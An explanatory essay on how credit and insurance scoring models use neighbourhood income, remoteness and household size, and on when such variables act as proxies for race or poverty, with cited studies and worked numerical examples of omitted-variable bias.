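# Neighbourhood income, remoteness and household size as proxies in models that score consumers

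## How consumer scoring models use facts about place and household

A consumer scoring model is a statistical formula that turns facts about a person into a number, which a firm uses to decide whether to deal with that person and at what price. Lenders use such models to predict whether an applicant will repay, insurers to predict what a policyholder will cost in claims, and sellers to predict what a customer will buy or pay. Many models use facts such as the average income of the person's neighbourhood, its distance from a city or from services, and the number of people in the home. These facts often improve the prediction, but they also correlate with race, ethnicity, family status and poverty, so a firm that uses them may treat people differently according to these characteristics without recording them.

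A consumer scoring model needs inputs, an outcome to predict, and a rule for turning the prediction into a decision. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues built a fairly typical one for credit in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They drew the inputs from several hundred variables in US credit files, including balances, payments, numbers of accounts and amounts past due. The outcome was default, defined as falling 90 or more days behind on at least one account within two years. They fitted the model to past borrowers with known outcomes, once with logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and once with XGBoost (which builds a long series of decision trees, each concentrating on the cases the previous one fitted poorly). Under their decision rule, the lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold and refuses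 the rest.

Each motor insurer models the expected claims cost of a policy from characteristics of the individual, the vehicle and the area, according to *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a study by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). That cost is the main component of the premium. In the FCA's data, the average expected cost was £329 and the average price before tax was £416.

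Less is publicly known about the scores that sellers use. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, describes scores built from age, ethnicity, gender, household income, zip code and purchases. According to the blog, consumers cannot see these scores, and firms could use them to set individual prices. The World Privacy Forum's *The Scoring of America* surveys such scores, including a set of credit statistics that rate a whole neighbourhood for financial risk.

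### Why firms add facts about place and household

Firms usually use facts about place and household because they lack good data on the individual. Even the Philadelphia data, which cover only people with a credit file, contain nothing on income or assets. Other applicants have almost no credit file, which credit bureaus call a "thin file". Equifax, which runs a credit bureau in New Zealand, says that about 15% of the applications it receives come with little or no credit information. For these applicants it uses "geodemographic" data, indicators of credit risk that it derives from the census for the area where the person lives. It defends the practice as a form of inclusion, since a lender with no information about an applicant may refuse them, demand a guarantor or ask for more documents.

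Equifax does the same in Australia. A spokesperson told The New Daily (2022) that area data were among the four main influences on a score in only 1.4% of cases and normally had no effect or a positive one. Equifax's *More Complete Picture of Thin File Borrowers Now Available* reports that a new score raised the Gini coefficient from the low 20s to the mid 40s for people new to the bureau, who make up about 4.5% of enquiries. The coefficient measures how well a score separates good payers from bad, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. It is hard to say how much the area data contributed, because the new score also used recent credit enquiries, buy-now-pay-later records and better matching of files, and Equifax gives no separate figure for the area data.

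*CRIF has a 'score' for almost everyone in Austria*, by the privacy group noyb, reports that the credit bureau CRIF says it has payment histories for only around 10% of the population, and that it scores most of the rest on age, gender and address alone. Banks, phone companies and energy suppliers buy the scores. noyb has since taken CRIF to court, so this is a litigant's account, although noyb also reports that CRIF has confirmed it has no information on income and assets.

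The weight that CRIF gives to address is unclear. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) analysed more than 28,000 scores, on a scale from 250 to 700, for people who had volunteered to request their data. The average was 523 in Vienna and 530 outside the three largest cities, a smaller gap than the one between men (522) and women (547). But averages for whole cities can hide large differences between streets, and the release names age as the greatest influence on scores, then quotes noyb's chairman saying it is address.

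In Finland in 2015, the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. He had no record of payment defaults, and the company never asked about his income. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the scoring system gave him points for his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, based on how common bad credit records were in each group. He lost points for living in a sparsely populated area, for being a man and for speaking Finnish rather than Swedish. A tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was discrimination. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said in a statement published by Equinet that other creditors appeared to score people similarly. Whether living in a rural area raises or lowers a score depends on who defaulted in the scorer's data. It lowered the man's score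 in Finland but was associated with slightly higher scores in noyb's Austrian sample.

Insurers also look at place because some of the risk comes from the place itself. The FCA mentions heavy traffic, theft and vandalism. Even a careful driver runs a higher risk of theft if she parks on a street with many thefts. The area figure then measures a cause of the loss and need not be a guess about the driver, though an insurer can use the same figure in both ways at once.

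Household size enters credit decisions because the same income leaves less for repayments when more people live on it. Australian banks check applicants' reported spending against the Household Expenditure Measure, a benchmark that the Melbourne Institute estimates by household type, income and location (metropolitan or not). The benchmark is meant as a reasonable lower bound on spending, and combines median spending on basic necessities with the 25th percentile of spending on more discretionary basics.

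Datasets used in credit scoring research contain similar facts. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) analyses Romanian consumer loans using data that include the number of household members and dependants. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) kept the 13 most relevant inputs from a large public dataset from the lender Home Credit, including the relative population of the applicant's region.

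### Individual-level and area-level variables

An individual-level variable records something about the person, such as her income or her claims history. An area-level variable is a figure for a place, which the firm assigns to everyone who lives there. American bank regulators, for instance, class a census tract as low- or moderate-income if its median income is below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, and a surgeon and a cleaner in the same tract get the same label.

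Some facts can be recorded for either an individual or an area. If an applicant states that four people live in her home, the lender has an individual-level variable; if the lender looks up the average household size for her postcode, it has an area-level one. Remoteness is a fact about a place, but unlike average income, it is also true of each person who lives there.

People's circumstances can differ widely from the average for their area. Australia's official indexes of advantage and disadvantage describe areas, not individuals, as the government research bureau BCARR points out, so a disadvantaged person may well live in a high-scoring area. For the United States, *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) cites a 1998 finding by Geronimus and Bound that incomes vary 89% as much within zip codes as in the population as a whole. If that still holds, a lender learns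 rather little about an applicant's income from her zip code.

### Protected attributes, sensitive attributes and the double stand-in

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids basing a decision on. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, among others, while the Fair Housing Act adds disability and familial status. A sensitive attribute is one that many people think should not count against someone, whether or not the law protects it. Poverty is the main example here. Neither law lists it, although income from public assistance is closely related, and Moldovan notes more generally that lenders may use unrestricted information about wealth or behaviour in ways that discriminate against vulnerable groups.

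A proxy is a variable that carries information about another attribute and can stand in for it in a model, though scholars disagree about exactly what makes a variable a proxy. Firms use neighbourhood income deliberately to estimate a person's own income. But both are correlated with race and ethnicity, so neighbourhood income also carries information about race, which the firm may not have intended to use. When an analyst fits the model to past defaults, neighbourhood income gets whatever weight predicts best, and that weight does not distinguish the part that comes from income from the part that comes from race.

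Place and household characteristics can be strongly correlated with ethnicity. Foodbank's *Demographic Breakdown of Community Clusters* (2022) profiles a cluster of remote Australian communities, called "Remote First Nations", in which 77.6% of residents are Indigenous. The average household has 3.8 people and an income of A$1,262 a week, or roughly A$330 per person. A lender that assumed an applicant from one of these communities was Indigenous would be right about three times in four. This is an extreme case, but weaker correlations are common. In England and Wales, where insurers say they collect no data on ethnicity, Barakov and colleagues found that average premiums and expected claims costs both rise with the share of minority ethnic residents in small areas of 1,000 to 3,000 people. The *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity* shows that expected costs also rise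 strongly with an area's share of people on low incomes.

American lenders once used place in this way openly. Redlining is the practice of withholding loans or insurance from neighbourhoods where many members of racial or ethnic minorities live. In 1935 a federal board asked the Home Owners' Loan Corporation to grade neighbourhoods in 239 cities by how safe they were for lending, and its maps outlined the lowest grade in red. About 85% of the people in the red areas were white, but the areas took in most of the country's urban African-American households. Historians dispute how far private lenders relied on these maps, but the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, explicitly told banks in its manuals to avoid areas with "inharmonious racial groups". Between 1945 and 1959 African Americans received less than 2% of federally insured home loans. Congress passed the Fair Housing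 Act in 1968 partly to end redlining. Yet in the 1980s the reporter Bill Dedman found that banks in Atlanta would often lend in lower-income white neighbourhoods but not in middle-income Black ones, which is hard to explain if the banks were using place only to guess at income.

United States law has two concepts for such harms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A lender does this if it charges one race more, or if it deliberately uses a proxy, such as a postcode, to get the same result. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group. A lender that refuses everyone from low-income districts, without considering race, may still cause disparate impact if the rule excludes far more members of one race and the lender has no adequate business reason for it. This is one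 reason American lenders are cautious about location. Meursault and colleagues note that variables identifying a person's area typically count as proxies and are off limits in lending decisions.

### An example with two districts

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications, half from a low-income district and half from a high-income one. The applicants belong to two ethnic groups, A and B. The lender sees each applicant's district but not their ethnic group.

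| District | Group | Applicants | Default rate | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | A | 3,000 | 14% | 420 |
| Low-income | B | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| High-income | A | 500 | 8% | 40 |
| High-income | B | 4,500 | 4% | 180 |

In the low-income district, 620 of the 5,000 applicants (12.4%) default. In the high-income district, 220 of the 5,000 (4.4%) do. If the lender knows only an applicant's district, these averages are its best predictions. It therefore assigns a 12.4% risk to group B members in the low-income district, who actually default at a rate of 10%, and a 4.4% risk to group A members in the high-income district, who actually default at a rate of 8%. Group A makes up 60% of applicants in the low-income district and 10% in the high-income district, so an applicant's district indicates something about their group as well as their income.

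Within each district, the default rate is four percentage points higher for members of group A than for members of group B. This gap comes from causes that the lender does not measure, such as having less savings to fall back on after losing a job, rather than from group membership itself. If the lender could measure all of these causes, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its prediction.

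## What makes a variable a proxy

Whether the district in this example is a proxy for ethnic group depends on the definition of a proxy, and researchers use several. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys these definitions and breaks each into relationships between the possible proxy, the attribute it may stand in for and the model's output. The paper contrasts two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association, and it could be true even if no lender looked at zip codes. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes how one model works. An analyst could check the association with census data, but would have to examine the model to find out how it uses zip codes.

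Two other cases are useful to compare with the district. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict some cancers. Suppose the law forbids the insurer to use genetic information. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a test for the gene variant behind the disease, which is more common in some racial groups than in others.

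### Correlation and capacity

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adopts the simplest definition, under which a proxy is any variable that correlates with a protected attribute. The district, the Facebook group and the sickle cell test all meet this definition. But calling the sickle cell test a proxy for race is strange, since it predicts the disease whatever a person's race. Upstart, an American lending company, rejects the definition as too broad in its explainer *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, because even traditional credit scores correlate with demographic attributes.

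Correlations also depend on the population. Tschantz points out that a variable might have no correlation with race across Georgia but a strong one in Atlanta. Correlations depend on the other inputs too. The language someone speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant when combined with the country they live in.

Other researchers define a proxy by its capacity, meaning how accurately someone could reconstruct the attribute from the variable. A variable that correlates weakly with the attribute can still reveal it for a few people. Suppose a lender records whether applicants bank with a small credit union that serves one immigrant community. Most of the community banks elsewhere, so the correlation is weak, yet an applicant who banks there almost certainly belongs to the community. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore judges a variable by its most revealing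 value, comparing how common that value is inside and outside the group. In the two-district example, 86% of group A and 31% of group B live in the low-income district, a ratio of about 2.8. Sharma leaves each firm to decide what ratio is too high. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) uses an even broader definition, requiring only that the variable reveal the attribute in some context.

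Datta and colleagues, whose work Tschantz discusses, require the attribute to predict the variable, as well as the reverse. A zip code might then not count as a proxy for race, because knowing someone's race hardly narrows down which of thousands of zip codes they live in. A model could still compute a proxy from the zip code, such as whether the area is mostly Black.

Tschantz's main worry about capacity is that so many variables have a little of it that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any input of being a proxy. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson also require the variable to influence the model's output, which changes the definition from "is a proxy for" to "uses as a proxy for". This excludes variables that a model ignores, but not the sickle cell test, which correlates with race and also determines the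 prediction.

### Predictive power that comes from the attribute

Prince and Schwarcz define a neutral practice as proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. Membership of the Facebook group predicts claims because members are more likely to come from families with BRCA-related cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, since it would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew everyone's genes. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on African Americans, because race does not explain why members make more claims. The sickle cell test is not a proxy for race either, since it would predict just as well if the model included race.

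This seems right for both cases, but it leaves open how much of the predictive power must come from the attribute. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, takes Prince and Schwarcz to mean all of it. She objects with a case she calls "Unintentional Redlining", in which a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and so disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Because zip code also correlates with wealth and income, it would still predict repayment after controlling for race. On that reading, zip code would not be a proxy for race, which Hellman finds hard to accept.

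Her objection depends on the word "only", but Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", so by their definition the zip code is a proxy if any of its usefulness comes from race. The objection does apply to stricter definitions. Upstart calls a variable a proxy if its predictive power comes "mostly" from a protected attribute, and gives the example of first names. A model might find that people called James and Mary repay less often than people called Michael and Jessica, but only because the first pair of names was popular in the 1950s and the second in the 1990s. The names would predict nothing within an age group, though few facts about place are such clear-cut proxies.

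Sharma, who works at Upstart but writes in a personal capacity, dislikes definitions of this kind because they depend on the outcome the model predicts. Under them, the same variable can be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of theft claims. This is inconvenient for a firm that wants a single list of suspect variables, though less of a problem for someone checking whether a particular model discriminates.

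### Deliberate substitution and causal descent

A firm can also choose a variable because it picks out a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz give the classic example of redlining, which many financial firms turned to once the law barred them from discriminating by race. If a definition requires this intention, the district is a proxy only if the lender chose it to exclude group A, and the Facebook group is not a proxy if the algorithm found it without instruction. Hellman notes that machine learning would then involve almost no proxies unless someone directed the program to find them. Intention is central in United States constitutional law, but Prince and Schwarcz say proxy discrimination can also occur without it.

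Tschantz reports that Kilbertus and colleagues instead define a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute affects, directly or indirectly, and that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. The district qualifies if belonging to group A affects where people can live, for instance because landlords turn its members away. The Facebook group qualifies if people join because of a genetic risk in the family. Tschantz's counterexample is an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so hires only people willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness to gather carts is plainly a proxy for low healthcare costs, even though it neither causes them nor results from them, since both come from good health.

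The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whose account Hellman describes, says a variable is a proxy only if there is a causal chain that starts with acts of discrimination against the group. This works well for zip codes in cities with a history of redlining. It probably doesn't cover the Facebook group, since people with a genetic condition would seek each other out even if society had never mistreated them.

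Hellman concludes that all these accounts describe something people mean by "proxy", and that one can choose among them only by asking what the word is for. She argues that in discrimination law, calling zip code a proxy for race should mean that we ought to judge decisions based on zip code as if they were based on race. Whether we should depends on why the law protects race. She thinks the law does so because treating people differently by race tends to demean them, and that the history of redlining makes zip code a plausible but close case. Tschantz thinks the charge of proxy discrimination gets stronger as more of the relationships hold, and he does not settle on one definition either.

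### Proxy discrimination as omitted-variable bias

Looking at predictive power has the advantage that an analyst can calculate how much of it comes from the attribute. If a model leaves out a variable that helps predict the outcome, variables correlated with the missing one take over some of its weight, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, applied the idea to scoring models, and Tschantz traces it to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

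Let x be 1 for applicants in the low-income district and 0 for the rest, and let g be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. The default rates in the example fit this equation exactly:

risk = a + b·x + c·g, where a = 4%, b = 6 points and c = 4 points

Living in the low-income district adds 6 points for members of either group, and belonging to group A adds 4 points in either district. Now leave out g. Let p₁ be group A's share of applicants in the low-income district (0.60) and p₀ its share in the high-income district (0.10). The average risk is a + b + c·p₁ in the low-income district and a + c·p₀ in the high-income one. Subtracting gives the weight that the model puts on the district:

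weight without the group = b + c × (p₁ − p₀) = 6 + 4 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 8 points

The district's weight in a model that omits ethnic group equals its weight in a model that includes it, plus the group effect times the difference in group share between the districts. Including the group reduces the gap between the districts from 8 points to 6, so a quarter of the original gap comes from the district's correlation with ethnic group. The remaining 6 points may still reflect income, jobs or anything else that differs between the districts. The district is therefore a proxy if the standard is "at least in part", but not if it is "mostly".

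To see who bears the cost, compare this lender with one that uses the 6-point gap and keeps the same average prediction of 8.4%.

| District | Group | Actual default rate | Score with 8-point gap | Score with 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | A | 14% | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Low-income | B | 10% | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| High-income | A | 8% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| High-income | B | 4% | 4.4% | 5.4% |

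The proxy effect adds 1 point to every score in the low-income district and subtracts 1 point from every score in the high-income one. Most of group A lives in the low-income district, so its average score rises by about 0.7 points, while group B's falls by about 0.4. But the model overstates risk most for the 2,000 members of group B in the low-income district, whose scores are 2.4 points too high. The proxy effect accounts for 1 of these points. The other 1.4 would remain even with the 6-point gap, because a model that uses only the district cannot distinguish the two groups.

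If the lender gave the model each applicant's group, the model would put the 4 points on the group and only 6 on the district, but the lender would then be basing scores on a protected attribute. Deleting the attribute is what moves the extra 2 points onto the district. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, give a formula that makes the mechanism plain. The best prediction without the attribute is an average of the predictions with it, weighted by the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to each group:

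- low-income district: 0.60 × 14% + 0.40 × 10% = 12.4%
- high-income district: 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 4% = 4.4%

The model in effect infers each applicant's group from the district, although nobody programmed it to and it has no data on groups. Lindholm and colleagues show that the effect disappears if the inputs carry no information about the attribute (here, p₁ = p₀) or if the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the inputs are known (c = 0).

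In the example, c is 4 points because group membership itself stands in for things such as savings. Good data on these missing causes would therefore also remove the district's extra weight. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination of this kind "indirect" if the lender could get data on the missing cause, and "opaque" if nobody can yet measure it. They use "causal" only for traits that themselves produce the outcome, such as the gene for Huntington's disease.

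*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) also treats proxy discrimination as a case of omitted-variable bias. If the other inputs can predict the attribute, the paper treats proxy discrimination as only plausible, but it counts a change in a variable's weight when the attribute is added to the model as direct evidence. The coefficient-shift test is based on this change, which can be hard to interpret. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, which tends to share weight between overlapping inputs. It gives two identical inputs a weight of 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 when the other is left out. Each input then looks like a proxy for the other, and the analyst needs outside knowledge to decide which one is the proxy.

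### Why flexible models find substitutes

In the example, the lender has only one input, so it is easy to see where the extra weight goes. With hundreds of inputs, that weight can spread over many of them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the term "redundant encodings", from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, for cases where other data already contain a person's membership of a protected group. Each input may reveal little by itself, just as a person's browsing history may reveal their gender even if no single website does.

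A machine-learning program tries many combinations of inputs and keeps those that reduce its errors on past data, regardless of why they work. If a protected attribute helps to predict the outcome and nothing else in the data captures the same information, any combination that partly reconstructs the attribute will reduce errors, so the program will tend to keep it even if nobody intends or notices this. Prince and Schwarcz call this result "virtually inevitable" in these conditions. In their view, removing the obvious proxies does not help much, because the program then uses less obvious ones. For example, an insurer's model without genetic tests or family history might rely on television habits, spending and location data instead.

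More flexible models can form proxies that simpler ones cannot. Tschantz gives a case in which the protected attribute equals the product of two inputs. A model that only adds weighted inputs cannot represent the product, but a model that can multiply them recovers the attribute exactly. Greater flexibility does not make every proxy more likely, though. If the data also contain a third input that roughly copies the attribute, the simple model may rely on it, while the flexible model does not need it.

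More data can also reduce proxy discrimination. Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, so a motor insurer that is not allowed to use sex has a reason to use a variable that correlates with it. Once the insurer can record sudden stops and other driving behaviour, sex and its substitutes add less to the prediction. The net effect of more data depends on whether they measure the cause of the loss or just describe the person in more detail.

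### Relevant predictors and biased outcomes

A variable can correlate with a protected attribute and still be relevant in its own right. In the example, 6 of the district's 8 points remain when the model includes the group. Such a variable may well have an unequal and possibly unjust effect, but the model is not using it as a substitute for the attribute. Many variables are partly relevant and partly proxies. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes how one can argue for excluding zip codes from a test for racial bias because they are proxies for race, and for including them because they carry legitimate information.

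A biased outcome measure is a different problem. Tschantz's example is a parole board that wants to predict who will reoffend but only has records of who was reconvicted. Those records miss reoffenders who were not convicted and include innocent people who were, and these errors may be more common for one group than another. Reconviction stands in for the outcome, not for a protected attribute, although people sometimes call it a "proxy" for reoffending.

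The two problems need different checks. Suppose lenders in the low-income district record missed payments more promptly, so that the data overstate default there by 2 points for both groups. The gap between districts would be 10 points in a model that uses only district, and 8 points in one that also includes group. An analyst comparing the two models would find the 2 points due to the correlation with group A but miss the 2 points due to bad records.

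### Income, flood risk and car theft

An applicant's own income correlates with race in many countries, so it is a proxy for race if correlation is enough. It also predicts repayment, since people repay loans out of their income. On Prince and Schwarcz's definition it is therefore mainly a relevant predictor, although a model that lacks data on wealth could give it some extra weight because of its correlation with race. Under the causal definitions, however, income may count as a proxy for race even if the lender has very good reasons to use it. Hellman notes that race can affect income through discrimination by employers or worse schooling. If the concern is poverty, "proxy" hardly fits, because a low income is a large part of being poor.

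The case for using income is weaker in motor insurance, where income is less directly linked to the loss. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, a 2022 paper, describes the American debate over credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims. Policymakers became less willing to accept these scores when the explanation appeared to be that people with low incomes claim more. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that poorer policyholders may claim more because they file claims for smaller losses. They add that much of the available evidence instead supports the insurers' explanation, that the scores measure how careful people are.

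Suppose a home insurer predicts flood damage from the height of each house above a river, and most of the low-lying houses belong to members of one ethnic group because other people once kept that group off the higher ground. Height correlates with ethnicity, and on Johnson's account it is a proxy because the pattern began with discrimination. But water damages a low-lying house whoever owns it, so adding ethnicity to the model should barely change the weight on height. Now suppose a lender uses the same measurement to predict default on small unsecured loans. Floods may cause a few of these defaults, but height would probably predict default mainly because it correlates with the income and ethnicity of the people who live by the river. Height can reveal ethnicity equally well in both models, but it is likely to serve as a proxy only in the lender's.

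A postcode with high car theft is harder to classify because the insurer can enter either the local theft rate or the postcode itself into its model. In a model of theft claims, the theft rate measures a cause of the loss, but the postcode can stand in for anything that distinguishes the people who live there, including their ethnicity. Whether theft is relevant also depends on the type of cover. The 2022 insurance paper cites an analysis by Larson and colleagues (2017), who found that average liability premiums at major American car insurers were 10% higher in zip codes associated with minority populations. Liability cover pays for harm to other people, so theft cannot explain that difference, though heavier traffic might explain some of it.

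## Neighbourhood income and what it reveals about a person

A postcode's average income describes the people who live there, unlike its theft rate, which describes what happens there. A firm that puts average income into a model is usually estimating one resident's income. Census and tax records show how accurate that estimate is and why it also carries information about race.

### From an address to an income figure

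A firm finds the census area that contains the applicant's address and copies that area's average or median income into the applicant's record. Hanley and Morgan (2008), in *On the validity of area-based income measures to proxy household income*, did this for most of British Columbia by linking postal codes in the province's health insurance register to average household incomes from the 2001 census. Canada's smallest census units hold 400 to 700 people. The usual unit in the United States is the census tract, which averages about 4,000 residents.

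The choice of area matters because area boundaries rarely follow differences between people. Holvoet, Blier-Wong and Antonio (2025) point out in *A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling* that post offices draw up postcodes to deliver mail. An insurer that prices by postcode may therefore charge two neighbours different premiums because a boundary runs between their houses. The figures can also be out of date and imprecise. Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place* that the main American source averages tract data over five years and has a much larger margin of error than the long census form it replaced.

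### How closely it tracks a person's own income

Hanley and Morgan compared the area figures with incomes confirmed by the tax authority for about 78% of the province's households. The rank correlation was 0.32, so the area figure accounted for about a tenth of the variation in households' income ranks (0.32 squared). When they divided both measures into tenths, the area figure put 15% of households in the correct tenth and 37% in that tenth or one next to it, compared with 10% and 28% by chance. Even in the richest tenth of areas, at least 4% of households had incomes in the lowest tenth.

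American data show much the same. Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, compared the household incomes of about 2.8 million adults with the median income of their census tracts. An analyst who used only whether a tract was above or below the national median to guess whether its residents' own household incomes were above or below the median would be wrong for 38% of people, compared with about half for a coin toss. The correlation between having an above-median household income and living in an above-median tract was 0.23.

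These correlations are low because most of the variation in income is among people in the same area, and an area average captures only the differences between areas. Merging areas can only turn differences between areas into differences within them, so larger areas give worse guesses. When Moss and colleagues replaced tracts with counties, the correlation fell to 0.16 and the share of people on the wrong side rose to 42%.

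Using smaller areas does not solve the problem. *Agreement between aggregate and individual-level measures of income and education*, a Canadian study of three groups of patients, found that 28% of people with asthma reported incomes between $20,000 and $50,000. Estimates based on the smallest census units put 50% of them in that band, and estimates based on larger tracts put 54% there. Area averages make people's incomes look closer to the middle than they are, so lenders who use them miss the poorest applicants in particular.

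Neighbourhood income predicts outcomes less strongly than a person's own household income. In Moss and colleagues' data, people with household incomes above the median had 68% lower odds of dying within seven years than other people. For residents of tracts above the median, the odds were only 22% lower. Neighbourhood income should also be the weaker predictor of other outcomes that depend on a person's own income, which may include loan default.

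A related mistake, the ecological fallacy, is to assume that a pattern among areas also holds among individuals. If default is more common in postcodes with low average incomes, a lender might conclude that poorer applicants are more likely to default. But the same pattern could arise if lenders charge more interest in those postcodes, causing residents at every income level to default more often. The postcode's average income would still help predict default, but not for the reason the lender assumed.

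Hanley and Morgan suggest that neighbourhood income can be a better guide to a person's long-run income than their own income in a single year, which may be unusually high or low. This would give a lender some reason to use both figures, at least if the neighbourhood carried no other information.

### Why it still signals race when incomes are equal

Strong evidence indicates that a lender can learn something about an applicant's race from neighbourhood income even when it already knows the applicant's own income. Lower average earnings among Black Americans therefore do not fully explain why neighbourhood income signals race, and measuring each applicant's income does not fully remove the signal.

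Reardon, Fox and Townsend (2015), in *Neighborhood Income Composition by Household Race and Income, 1990–2009*, estimated the median income of the tracts where households of each race and income level lived. The census does not publish full tables of race by income for each tract, so they reconstructed these from partial tables and then fitted smooth curves. The table gives their 2009 estimates of neighbourhood median income, expressed as percentiles of the national distribution of household income.

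| Household's own income | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 43.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 45.3 |
| 50th percentile | 50.1 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 55.2 |
| 90th percentile | 64.3 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 69.8 |

A Black household at the 50th percentile of income typically lived in a slightly poorer neighbourhood than a white household at the 10th. White households with an income of $11,800 lived in neighbourhoods with a median income of roughly $45,000. Hispanic households needed an income of about $45,000 to live in comparable neighbourhoods, and Black households about $60,000. Over this range, neighbourhood income differed at least as much with race as with a substantial rise in household income. White households at the 50th percentile lived in neighbourhoods 6.7 points higher in income than white households at the 10th, and 7.9 points higher than Black households at the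 50th.

These are averages, and many Black households live in richer areas than white households with the same income. In some metropolitan areas, Reardon and colleagues found gaps of 20 to 30 points between Black or Hispanic households and white households with similar incomes, and in others essentially none.

More recent figures are similar. Bayer, Charles and Park (2021), in *Separate and Unequal*, used census survey data for 2014 to 2018 and found that white households with an income of $60,000 lived in tracts with an average median income of $65,000, against $53,000 for Black households with the same income. In New York the gap was $30,000. Logan, Stults and McKane (2022), in *Less Separate, No Less Unequal*, measured neighbourhood poverty in metropolitan areas from 2015 to 2019. The average Black household with an income of $100,000 or more lived in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate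 of 12.3%, compared with 7.6% for white households in the same bracket and 13.3% for white households with less than $45,000. In 1980, affluent Black households had lived in poorer neighbourhoods than poor white ones, so there has been some progress. But the neighbourhood poverty rate for affluent Black households was still about 1.6 times that for affluent white households, as it was in 2008 to 2012.

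Suppose a model scores 1,000 loan applicants who all earn $60,000. Of these, 800 are white and 200 are Black, and 30% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants live in low-income tracts.

| Tract | White applicants | Black applicants | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 240 | 120 | 33.3% |
| Higher-income | 560 | 80 | 12.5% |

Among applicants with the same income, the chance that an applicant is Black is one in eight in one type of tract and one in three in the other. Analysts who estimate race from an address rely on such patterns. If Black applicants default 4 percentage points more often than white applicants within each type of tract, for reasons the lender does not measure, the omitted-variable formula gives the tract an extra weight of 4 × (0.333 − 0.125), or about 0.8 percentage points. Adding applicants' own income to the model reduces this proxy effect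 only to the extent that income explains where people live.

Part of the remaining signal may be relevant to a lender. Bayer and colleagues cite an analysis by Aliprantis and others in which differences in wealth explain about 30% of the racial gap in neighbourhood quality. Savings help people repay loans, so a lender that knows income but not wealth learns something useful from the neighbourhood. The other causes that Bayer and colleagues discuss have no obvious connection to repayment. Some households prefer neighbours of their own race, and in most American cities almost no neighbourhoods have both high incomes and a large share of Black residents, so affluent Black families have to choose between the two. Housing discrimination restricts their choices further, and its effects on where people live look the same in the data as the effects of preference.

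How much neighbourhood income reveals about a person's race also depends on the size of the area. In *Validity of geographic-level social determinant of health metrics in pancreatic neuroendocrine tumors*, a study of only 179 American patients, median neighbourhood income was about $34,000 for Black patients and $53,000 for white patients. The gap narrowed to $13,000 when the researchers used zip codes, and almost disappeared when they used counties. A lender could weaken the proxy by using larger areas, but it would also learn less about income.

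### Australian credit scores

Equifax's use of area data in Australia drew criticism when the press reported it in early 2022. *Equifax is now using postcodes in its credit rating decisions*, an article in the mortgage trade magazine MPA, reports that the company holds credit information on nearly 20 million Australians. It quotes the founder of a credit repair firm, who objected that someone from a poorer suburb could get a lower score. A critic in The New Daily went further and said that a lender cannot tell from a postcode whether a customer can afford the repayments. That is a little too strong, since area income is somewhat informative about a person's own income, but the link is weak enough that his objection is understandable.

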